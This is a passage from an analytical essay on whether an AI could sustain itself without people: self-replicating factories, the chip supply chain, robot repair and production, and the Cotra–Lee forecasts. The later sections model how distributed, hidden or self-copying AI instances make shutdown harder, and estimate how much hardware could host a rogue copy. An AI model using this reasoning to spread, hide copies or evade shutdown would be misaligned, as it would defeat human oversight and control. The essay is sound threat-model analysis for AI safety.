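If a machine is half iron and 1% copper, supplying the copper requires digging more than 180 times as much lunar soil as supplying the iron. Lunar soil in the study is 13.2% iron, and the assumed recovery is 93%, so R for iron is 0.5 / (0.93 × 0.132), or about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so R for copper is about 750 kilograms.

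Freitas and Gilbreath found the same pattern with three more realistic lists of ingredients. Each reached over 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil processed per kilogram of output. Full closure took 45 kilograms for the team's own design, which used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a list of 84 elements based on what American industry consumed in the 1970s. They suggested it may be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and import the rest, which they called "vitamin parts" because the human body also has to get some things ready-made.

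Parts cause a similar problem. To make a missing part, the factory may need a new machine, and that machine contains parts that the factory also can't make yet. Suppose each part requires *r* new parts on average. A design that starts with *n* parts then grows to

n(1 + r + r² + …) = n / (1−r)

provided *r* is less than one. With 10,000 parts to begin with, the total is 20,000 if *r* is 0.5, but 100,000 if *r* is 0.9 and a million if *r* is 0.99. If *r* is one or more, the list never ends. Real designs would not have the same *r* at every step, but the calculation explains why a factory that looks almost complete may be a long way from complete. Freitas and Zachary said in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". Some equipment also stops working well below a certain size. They cite a minimum of about one tonne for one kind of chemical plant, however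 little the factory needs from it.

Chips are the standard example of a vitamin part. Freitas and Merkle quote the researcher Friedman, who pointed out that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips. A rocket can carry a few ounces of chips to a Moon base far more cheaply than it can carry the plant to make them. The NASA team included a chip plant anyway and estimated its mass at seven tonnes.

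An AI is in a different position from the Moon base. It could import bearings and make do with worse ones, but it needs accelerators to run. However, parts light enough to send to the Moon are also light enough to stockpile.

Some designers try to avoid chips altogether. Ellery proposes a self-replicating machine built around two components that it could 3D-print for itself, the electric motor and the vacuum tube, which did the switching in early computers. This might be enough to control a digging robot. But vacuum tubes could hardly run a large AI model, since a single Nvidia H100 contains 80 billion transistors and each tube would replace only one or a few of them. Cotra mentions a more exotic possibility, in which very capable AIs develop tiny machines that copy themselves from common elements, as bacteria do. Such machines might need far less equipment relative to what they produce.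 Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of equipment to product at about 35,000 to one for a chip-making machine, but only about 50 to one for a molecular arm that would make its own parts and so far exists only as a design.

### One accelerator, traced back to the mine

The silicon in an accelerator starts as ordinary quartz. Furnaces turn the quartz into crude silicon, and chemical plants purify it. Wafer makers then melt the silicon and pull a single large crystal from it. The crucible that holds the melted silicon has to be made of exceptionally pure quartz, or it would contaminate the crystal. Most quartz that pure comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene briefly halted production in 2024.

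Wafer makers cut the crystal into thin discs and polish them. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, supply about half of the world's wafers. This stage is less concentrated than the stages before and after it, and a buyer who lost one supplier could probably find another eventually.

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. One of these machines weighs well over 100 tonnes, more than the whole lunar seed, including its seven-tonne chip plant. ASML depends on thousands of suppliers, including the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

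The chip plant, or fab, coats, prints, etches and cleans the wafer in hundreds of steps over about three months. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors for Nvidia and most other AI chip designers. In Asterisk, Cotra calls TSMC the bottleneck because AI companies want more chips than it is preparing to make. At the end of 2024, TSMC had more than 80,000 employees and ASML had more than 40,000, not counting their suppliers' staff.

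A finished processor still has to be packaged, which means joining it to stacks of fast memory on a shared base. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all of this memory. TSMC does much of the packaging itself. The packaged processor then goes into a server, and the server into a building that needs transformers, switches, cables and cooling equipment. More companies make large transformers than make advanced chips, but a new transformer can take two years or more to arrive, and making one requires special steel and a lot of skilled manual work.

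This concentration strongly supports premise 3, but mainly for the newest chips. A few companies could nearly halt the production of new AI chips, and an AI that wanted to take over production, or people watching for such an attempt, would know where to look. But an AI would not have to reproduce today's supply chain exactly. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, which is still in use, without extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML has competitors for the older kind of lithography machine. Older chips would be easier to make, but they would do less work per unit of electricity and would still require pure silicon, gases, chemicals, pumps and a clean building.

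### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even with all the machines in place, somebody has to know how to run them. In Asterisk, Lee thinks that if every employee of the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and rarely write down.

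In the lunar study's terms, this is a gap in information closure. Freitas and Merkle argue that computer viruses prove complete information closure is possible, since they copy themselves without human direction. The example doesn't seem to prove this, because a virus, like a botnet, relies on computers that people maintain, and copying itself doesn't require working out why a batch of wafers came out badly.

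Cotra gives two replies to Lee. The first is that AI companies will have trained their systems on this knowledge before it is needed, because automating the work of a Taiwanese fab engineer would be profitable. They could do this with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from the results. The second is that AIs may become so good at learning in general that they could pick up the knowledge themselves, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and experimenting until they improved.

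The argument about profit is easier to check, and Lee has doubts about it. He suspects that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and keep people largely to fix machines. Replacing those people would save wages but might not produce many more chips. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more fabs. Clara Collier, who interviewed them both, adds that attempts to make chips in the United States have run into a shortage of trained staff. If a lack of expertise limits expansion, teaching that expertise to machines would be very profitable.

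Collier asks who would bother to train an AI on the thousands of obscure components further up the supply chain. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would cover them, much as language models learned many different tasks from one broad body of training. Her case for those jobs therefore rests almost entirely on general ability, and nobody can test it until such robots exist.

Lee's thought experiment also has to account for how long an AI's existing hardware would last. If relearning chip production took 30 years, only about 7% of the AI's accelerators would still work by then, at a failure rate of 9% a year. If an unusually capable AI needed five years, 64% would. During that time it would also have to keep the electricity on, which takes tacit knowledge too. Lee's estimate of decades is a guess about human engineers, and there is little evidence on how much faster an AI would be. An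 AI would have the advantage that it could copy anything one instance learned to all the others.

### How many people AI needs now

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population, but says she does not know the number. Lee agrees, but neither gives a calculation, and nobody seems to have published a count. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain, recording what people and machines do at each stage, and then to repeat the exercise to see how fast the number of people needed falls.

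One difficulty is deciding which workers to count. The 120,000 or so employees of TSMC and ASML are a little over 1% of even ten million people, so most of her total would have to work elsewhere, such as in mines, chemical works, power companies, shipping and construction. Collier points out that it is hard to separate the chips and energy that AI uses from the rest of the economy. A strict count might include the farmers who feed fab engineers, but if AI replaced the engineers, it would no longer need those farmers either.

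The number of people an AI would need also depends on the period, since it would need power grid workers long before it needed new chips. Cotra's figure of tens of millions seems to cover the whole supply chain, including making new chips, so it isn't an estimate of how many people would have to stop work to shut down the AI that exists now.

Counting employees would also fail to show how many people could die without affecting the AIs, which is Cotra's question. Companies employ some people they could do without in an emergency and others they could not replace. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese plant, planned for 1980, where robots would build other robots with only 100 supervisory staff. They expected it to need less than a tenth of the usual workforce even after it expanded. But if those 100 people were there to fix whatever the robots could not, the plant would depend on human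 labour as much as one with a full workforce, even though it employed fewer people.

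## Whether machines can take over the maintenance work

People still do nearly all the repair work in the industries that AI depends on. Premise 3, that only people can maintain and supply the hardware, will hold as long as this continues. Forecasts of how long it will continue range from less than five years to forever.

### What robots do now

In a modern chip plant, overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes and robot arms load them, almost without people, but technicians repair the machines. Driverless trucks have hauled iron ore in Western Australia for more than a decade, and mechanics maintain the trucks. Four-legged robots patrol some power stations, reading gauges, looking for overheating parts and reporting faults to staff. In data centres, robots fetch tapes from large storage archives, and some operators have tested robots that swap failed drives.

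Robots could probably take over repairs soonest in data centres. The floors are flat, the parts are standard, and many repairs consist of unplugging a part and plugging in a replacement. Faults vary much more in a mine or a power station.

Most robots made today cannot repair anything. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each kind manufacturers produced in 2025.

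| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security, surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Various, with a recent surge in military use |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaners |

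Humanoids matter most here, because people designed mines, chip plants and power stations for human bodies. Their numbers have kept growing quickly. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives the figure for the first half of 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter alone, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is about as many as in the whole of 2025. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be around 54,000, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. (The estimates for the two years come from different compilers, so this is rough.)

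Few of these robots do work that an AI would need. Counterpoint found that most of the growth came from jobs such as guiding visitors, greeting customers and serving in shops. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Some of its other robots load machines and assemble parts, but Counterpoint says factory and warehouse use is generally still at the trial stage. It expects faster growth there in the first half of 2027.

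### Hands and breakdowns

Lee, the journalist who debated Cotra in Asterisk, says dancing is easier for a robot than picking something up without crushing it. Dancing is mostly physics that engineers can calculate, whereas gripping requires exactly the right force. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move in many directions, and Lee doesn't think current robots come close. Collier, the interviewer, mentions an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. If so, nobody could collect the data to train a robot in that skill. She also gives the usual reply that robots might use different senses, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for weaker vision.

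A robot might not need humanlike hands to do most of the work. Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee himself says that people could fit machines with bigger knobs if robots were cheap and reliable but clumsy. That would help more in a new factory than in an old one, where someone would first have to replace the existing knobs.

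Durability may be a bigger problem than dexterity, but there is less evidence about it. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how long humanoid robots work between repairs. As an illustration, Lee contrasts a prototype that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days with a human body, which can work for decades.

Even frequent breakdowns might take little labour to repair. If each robot broke down once a week and another robot needed eight hours to fix it, repairs would take up about 5% of the robots' time. Spare parts would be harder to provide. A million such robots would need 52 million repairs a year. If each repair required a new reducer, a precision gear that turns a motor's speed into force at a joint, the robots would use about three times the roughly 17 million that Denain and Rivière estimate the world makes. A thousand robots would need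 only 52,000 reducers a year. Lee accepts that an AI could tolerate robots that break weekly if it needed just a thousand of them.

### Machines that repair or build machines

Factories have used robots to build robots for decades. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc runs plants where robotic arms assemble more robotic arms for weeks at a time with no one present, but people supply many of the components and do the maintenance. RepRap, a 3D printer first developed at the University of Bath, can print many of its own plastic parts, but a person has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the new printer.

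The most ambitious recent experiment is a Columbia University study, published in *Science Advances*, of robots that "grow" and "heal" by taking in parts from other robots (Columbia Engineering, *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*). In *Robot Metabolism*, an earlier version of the study, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for this process. A robot may get help only from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robots or robot parts.

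The building block is a motorised bar, 28 centimetres long, that can lengthen by half and has a magnet at each end. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then combined into a flat shape. The flat shape crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two-thirds faster.

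Human operators steered the bars from a keyboard, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. The researchers had used a simulation to find a layout in which the folding would work, and they built the ledge and an obstacle to match. People also supplied the bars fully built, with motors, electronics and batteries inside. In the lunar factory study's terms, the experiment had very little closure of parts or information.

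The repairs were limited too. When the robots fell off a 30-centimetre ledge and came apart, operators put each of three shapes back together, but several attempts failed. No bars broke in those tests. In a separate test, a tetrahedron dropped a "dead" bar and replaced it with one it found. This counts as repair by replacement, but nothing in the experiment could mend the dead bar or make another.

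To test how much the operators mattered, Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the bars moved at random. The flat shape formed in 44.3% of the runs, but the tetrahedron never formed. They argue that it would have formed eventually, since it is physically possible, and that the bars could therefore grow even without guidance. They may be right, but zero successes in 2,000 runs suggests a probability below about 0.15% per run. A capable AI could replace the operator, so the need for an operator is less of an obstacle than the need for finished bars.

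### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

In her January 2026 post, Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. They agree on the definition and largely on the state of robots today, so their forecasts differ because of a few specific judgments about the future.

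Cotra and Lee's first disagreement is about whether software or hardware limits robots more. Cotra thinks software is the bigger bottleneck, as she believes it was for self-driving cars, so better software could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee accepts that the necessary intelligence might arrive within ten years but doubts there would be enough good robot bodies for it to operate.

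One way to separate the two is to have a person control the robot remotely. Students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that could vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal this way. The robots can do much less on their own, which supports Cotra's view. But cooking a meal isn't much like servicing a chip-making machine, and a short demonstration can't show whether a robot will last for years.

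Lee's doubts about repair cost come from the example of Starship, a company he visited six years before the debate. Its small wheeled robots delivered lunch so well that he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He is not sure exactly why, but he suspects that maintenance and low profits are part of the reason. He also thinks that for most tasks a simpler robot is already cheaper, more durable and easier to repair than a humanoid.

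He worries about the last 1% of tasks for a similar reason. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. That difference matters in a long process. If each of 500 steps has a 99% chance of succeeding without human help, the whole process has a 0.7% chance. At 99.99% per step, it has a 95% chance. Cotra expects AI to be able to recover from its own mistakes, which would make it do much better than this calculation suggests.

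Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence defines three levels of automation for a sector. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything in it, however inefficiently. It reaches "parity" when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. No major sector has reached even adequacy. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce, but if every person stopped farming, output would fall to zero. Cotra argues that progress towards self-sufficiency can be almost invisible in output figures until machines take over the last human task.

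Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Her forecast for robots depends heavily on this forecast for software, because the resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data. Automating mines and chip plants would then mostly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

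They also differ on how many robots would be enough. Cotra talks about millions, while Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots spread around the world, and expects this to take 10 to 20 years from the first working prototype. He agrees that growth is fairly predictable once mass production starts, but points out that the robots also have to last. The number in use levels off at annual production multiplied by average lifetime. If factories made 3 million robots a year, that would be 15 million robots with a five-year lifetime, but only about 58,000 with a one-week lifetime.

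Cotra and Lee both name evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would push back her dates for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated, and she would like to see progress in robot hands plotted over time. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. Humanoid shipments are rising rapidly in 2026, so by his own test he should move somewhat towards Cotra's view. He might answer that rising shipments don't show that robots are replacing repair workers, since a robot may be used to greet visitors at a theme park.

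*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) suggests that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology. Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that an AI would need, such as self-repair, spare parts supply and self-replication, and asked several language models to rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 5. The list is useful, but the estimate of a century is weak evidence because the rating scale defined level 5 as a problem that might take over a century, and the models had no special knowledge of robotics.

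### How fast robots could multiply

Even if somebody built an excellent robot tomorrow, factories would need time to make millions. Denain and Rivière imagine that demand suddenly becomes almost unlimited at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The supply of reducers limits production most. The world makes about 3 million of one type and 2 million of another each year. A basic humanoid needs six of the first and four of the second, so either type alone limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Hands with more joints would lower that limit.

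But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. They checked these estimates against historical cases such as American fighter production in the Second World War, which went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. They assume that people run the factories, and mostly leave out the possibility that robots build more robots.

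Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, focus on that possibility, which they call an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases. In the first, AIs direct human workers; in the second, robots and factories can reproduce without people; and in the third, manufacturing places individual atoms. They discuss doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

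The physicist Damon Binder discusses his slower, better-grounded estimate in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to work out how fast an economy could reproduce its buildings and machinery if labour were free. He finds that they could double about once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. But assuming free labour means assuming that robots can already do every job, so his estimate applies only after the problems that Lee worries about have been solved.

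Even with annual doubling, it would take a little over 11 years to get from the 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 to 100 million robots, and just under 15 to reach a billion. Lee estimates 10 to 20 years for that stage. He and Binder seem to disagree much less about the speed of growth than about when it could begin.

Growth might also speed up as robots improved their own production. *The industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a time *T* and the growth rate doubles after every *k* doublings, the total time for all further growth is

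kT(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2kT

With *T* at one year, the formula gives infinitely many robots after two to ten years, which is impossible, so some physical limit must slow growth before then. Past rates of improvement are also an uncertain guide, because computer chips have improved far faster than farming.

Energy is one such limit, as a reader of the essay pointed out. Suppose the robots run on solar panels, and each panel takes a time *P* to generate the energy used to make it. If all the electricity goes into making more panels, their number doubles in *P* × ln 2, or about 0.69*P*. At present *P* is roughly a year, so the doubling time is about eight months. The robots and factories need energy as well, so the real doubling time would be longer. Doubling every week would require panels that take only ten days to generate the energy used to make them, or a different source of power.

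### Starting again from a few robots

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks an AI could do without people long before robots filled the world's factories. He imagines that everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as John von Neumann running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots it controls. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap. Byrnes says solar panels last 30 years and GPUs could last for decades with care, so the growing number of AIs would have plenty of time to relearn how to make chips.

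A critic replied that the robots, panels and chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry, mainly because he expected the electricity grid to fail within days. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. Many home solar systems do shut down when the grid fails, but he thought a good electrical engineer could rewire one using car batteries and common parts. The critic then conceded that an AI in this position could rebuild, "painfully" and slowly. They had disagreed mostly about which scenario they were discussing.

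The scenario still depends on how much hardware the AI needs. Teague and colleagues estimate that a data centre draws about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100. A 400-watt solar panel produces around 70 watts averaged over day and night, so a single H100 would need just over 20 panels, and DeepSeek R1 does not fit on one H100. Byrnes expects future AI to be far more efficient, with human-level ability on a single chip or less, and his argument depends on something like this being true.

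It also depends on whether the robots can build faster than they break. Suppose each robot builds new ones at an average rate *b* and breaks beyond repair at a rate *d*. If *d* is equal to or greater than *b*, the group eventually dies out. If *b* is greater, a group of *n* robots still has some chance of dying out through early bad luck, which is

(d / b)^n

If robots last a year on average and each builds a new one every six months, a group that starts with two has a 25% chance of dying out, but a group that starts with ten has only about a 0.1% chance. If they last a month and build at the same rate, the group will die out however many it starts with. The critic's figure of "weeks or months" would therefore mean that robots couldn't keep themselves going, if it held for robots that repair one another with scavenged parts, but nobody has tested whether it does.

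Another sceptic suggested that even with 10,000 robots, an AI would struggle to survive more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs. The reply was that an AI would inherit the world's existing hardware and might not need new chips for a century. Given the failure rates in data centres, that looks optimistic for chips in constant use. At 9% a year, about 1.1 million of 100 million GPUs would still work after 50 years, and about 12,000 after a hundred. Chips left switched off in their packaging might last much longer.

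Fifty years might be enough time to restart chip production. Byrnes points out that the existing industry has aimed for low cost, and an AI could choose simpler methods. For example, it could draw circuits with a beam of electrons. This is very slow, but the machines are much easier to build than ASML's, and an AI with enough robots could run millions of them. It would still need pure silicon, chemicals and clean rooms. The critic who mentioned the grid thought it would take at least 300 to 3,000 years before an AI could keep producing robots, because it would have little computing power and the easily accessible resources would be gone. If 9% failed each year, none of the 100 million GPUs would last 300 years.

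All of this assumes that nobody is left to interfere. If people were still around, they could easily stop two robots dismantling a data centre once they found them.

### Machines that grow

Living cells already copy themselves, as the lunar factory was supposed to do. In good conditions, some bacteria can do this in about 20 minutes using simple nutrients. Cotra thinks machines that copy themselves like cells might make AI self-sufficient before robots do, if a very capable AI directed people and robots in the laboratory research needed to invent them. Byrnes suggests growing brain-like computing devices in vats, from plants and oxygen. He argues that such devices must be possible because brains exist.

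Bacteria are attractive because they multiply quickly. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and 60 doublings would turn one into roughly a tonne. At three hours per doubling, this would take at most a week and a half if the cells had enough food and could shed their heat and waste. In practice, a shortage of food or a buildup of heat or waste usually stops the growth much earlier.

But a tonne of bacteria can't run an AI model. Somebody would have to design cells that compute, connect them, and find a way to load the model's weights or train a new system. The human brain shows that living tissue can support intelligence on about 20 watts, but engineers might not be able to grow such a device to order or run software written for GPUs on it. Byrnes's argument establishes that something of this kind is possible but gives little indication of how long it would take to invent.

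Other proponents want to build with molecules. The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that tiny "assemblers" could build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers, by positioning reactive molecules precisely. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that this could not work because a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms and there is no room for enough "fingers" to control them all. He also argued that the fingers would be made of atoms, so the atoms they held might stick to them.

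Drexler answered that his design had no such fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, as proof that molecular machines can assemble complicated products reliably. Smalley replied that ribosomes work in water, so they cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler's machines would work in a vacuum or a dry environment, so the ribosome is much weaker evidence for them. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast or how accurately such systems would work, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler since.

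Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, because she thinks systems far more intelligent than people might quickly discover radically new technology. Lee agrees that enough clever AIs would probably find something, but he thinks it could take decades. The main reason for doubt is the need for experiments, since an AI can design a molecule in seconds but still has to wait for someone to make and test it. The AI would need people for this laboratory work until robots can do it.

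## Why spreading over many machines makes shutdown harder

As long as people still do the repairs, they can also switch off any machines they can reach. Premise 4 of the dependence argument requires that they can do this wherever the AI runs. That is much harder for an AI with a thousand copies in twenty countries than for one in a single building. But "distributed" covers several arrangements, and one of them makes shutdown easier.

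### Copies, pieces and owners

An AI may run as full copies in several places, each with its own server and file of weights. Commercial models already run this way because no single server could handle millions of users. To shut the AI down, people have to stop every copy.

Engineers can also split one copy across linked machines, with each machine holding some of the model's layers. Each machine passes its results to the next to produce each token, so the model stops if any piece is missing. Suppose a model runs on ten such machines, and people have an independent 50% chance of stopping each one. The chance that they stop at least one, and therefore the model, is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. If each machine held a full copy instead, they would have to stop all ten, and the chance of that would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

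Spare copies of each piece make a split model harder to shut down. If three machines hold each of the ten pieces, people have to stop all three copies of at least one piece. With the same even chance of stopping each machine, they succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5³)^10, or about 74%.

Finally, the hardware may belong to several companies or be in several countries, so more people have to agree to a shutdown. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, as a user of data centres owned by Amazon, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the cloud company Fluidstack. OpenAI plans to use a site in the United Arab Emirates owned by the Emirati company G42. OpenAI could stop its own software there, but G42 would control the power.

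### The chance of stopping every copy

Suppose an AI runs as *n* full copies and people stop each one with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping them all is

P = p^n

If each of 100 copies independently has a 99% chance of being shut down, the chance of shutting down all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. On average, one copy survives. The table shows how quickly the chance of shutting down every copy falls as the number of copies grows.

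| Copies | 99% chance for each | 99.9% for each | 99.99% for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | 0.005% | 37% |

In practice, some copies would be harder to stop than others. The chance of stopping every copy is at most the chance of stopping the hardest one, so a single copy on hardware nobody knows about could bring that chance close to zero, even if people stopped the other 99.

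It is also a strong assumption that each copy's shutdown succeeds or fails independently. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from a few cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Each cloud company can stop every copy in its buildings. If 100 copies run in five clouds, 20 in each, and each company carries out the shutdown with 99% probability, the chance of stopping them all is 0.99^5, or 95%. With independent shutdowns, one or two copies would often be left running. Here there is a 5% chance that at least 20 are, though the average is still one.

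Copies in different clouds may also share an electricity grid. Texas has 15 of the large AI sites that Epoch AI covers, more than any other state, and most of Texas is on its own grid. Governments can also act against many copies at once, for example by making a company's operating licence depend on shutting them down.

A single problem can also keep every copy running. If the 1% chance of failure came entirely from cases where nobody gives the shutdown order in time or a court blocks it, either all 100 copies would stop or none would. The chance of stopping them all would then be 99%, the same as for a single copy.

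If an AI runs only where its developer put it, the true figure is probably much closer to 99% than to 37%, because the developer has a list of the servers. But copies that somebody has stolen or hidden would share fewer weak points, and 99% would be a generous guess for each of them.

### When the copies multiply

If the surviving copies can make new ones, shutting them all down depends on how fast people remove copies compared with how fast the copies multiply. Suppose each copy makes new copies at an average rate *r*, and people remove each copy at an average rate *s*. If *s* is at least as large as *r*, the copies are certain to die out. If *s* is smaller, the probability that they die out is (s / r)^n, where *n* is the starting number of copies.

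People's chance of removing every copy of an AI depends heavily on how many copies exist when they begin. Suppose each copy makes one new copy a week on average, and people remove each copy at an average rate of 0.5 a week. They have a 50% chance of eventually removing every copy if they start when there is one, but only a 0.1% chance if they start when there are ten. If they raise the removal rate to 0.9, their chance is 35% starting from ten copies and 0.003% starting from 100.

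Even when an AI's copies are certain to die out, it can take a long time. If each copy replicates at rate r and people remove each copy at rate s, the average number left from an initial n copies after time *t* is n·exp(−(s−r)t). Suppose each copy replicates once a week on average. If people remove copies at a rate of two per copy per week, a thousand copies fall to an average of one after about seven weeks. If the removal rate is only 1.1, it takes about 69 weeks.

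The formula assumes that both rates stay constant and that there is always another server to copy to. In practice, people would probably find the most visible copies early and take longer to remove the rest, but they would also learn what to look for. The supply of servers would limit the number of copies too, perhaps severely for a large model.

### How many machines could run a copy

Most leading developers do not publish the size of their models, but a trillion weights is a reasonable estimate for a large one. Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developer published the weights in 2025, has about that many. At one byte per weight, the weights take up 1 terabyte of accelerator memory, and the requests in progress need some more. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 accelerators has 1.13 terabytes, which leaves little to spare, and one with eight B200s has about 1.5. A server with eight of the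 older H100s has only 0.64, so a copy of the model would need two of them.

Nobody seems to have counted the servers that could do this, but one can estimate the number. Epoch AI measures the world's AI hardware by computing power, in units called H100-equivalents. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

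The world's AI hardware at the end of 2025 could have held roughly a million copies of a trillion-weight model if it had been doing nothing else. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a server with eight B200s counts as about 18. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents would make about 1.1 million such servers, each holding one copy. The answer is similar for the older H100s, because a copy needs 16 of them. The number is higher now, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year.

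Most of this hardware is already busy, and its owners have good reason to notice an intruder. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, the figure from Teague and colleagues, a server with eight of them draws about 12 kilowatts including cooling, as much as ten American homes. It also costs a few hundred thousand dollars. An unknown program that took over such a server would displace work that somebody was paying for.

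Smaller models would be much harder to contain. A model with 8 billion weights runs on a home computer with a good graphics card, and there are far more of those than AI servers. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one byte also halves the hardware needed for a large model. So the number of places where a dangerous AI could run depends on how small it can be, which nobody knows.

### Who owns the hardware

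Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or any computing power they rent abroad.

Location gives a slightly different picture. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The other 18% is in the rest of the world. The table shows the five largest sites that Epoch AI knows of and three smaller ones outside the United States. (The figures for the smaller sites date from the first half of 2026.)

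| Site | Country | Owner or operator | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | United States | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | United States | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |
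| Nusajaya | Malaysia | DayOne | Not listed | 280,000 |
| Zhangbei | China | Alibaba | Alibaba | 130,000 |
| Batam | Indonesia | Oracle | Not listed | 84,000 |

The five largest sites together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. That is about an eighth of the world's total, assuming the total grew at a rate of 2.6-fold a year and so roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a firmer estimate that the 86 sites it tracked held 44% of global AI computing power in September 2026.

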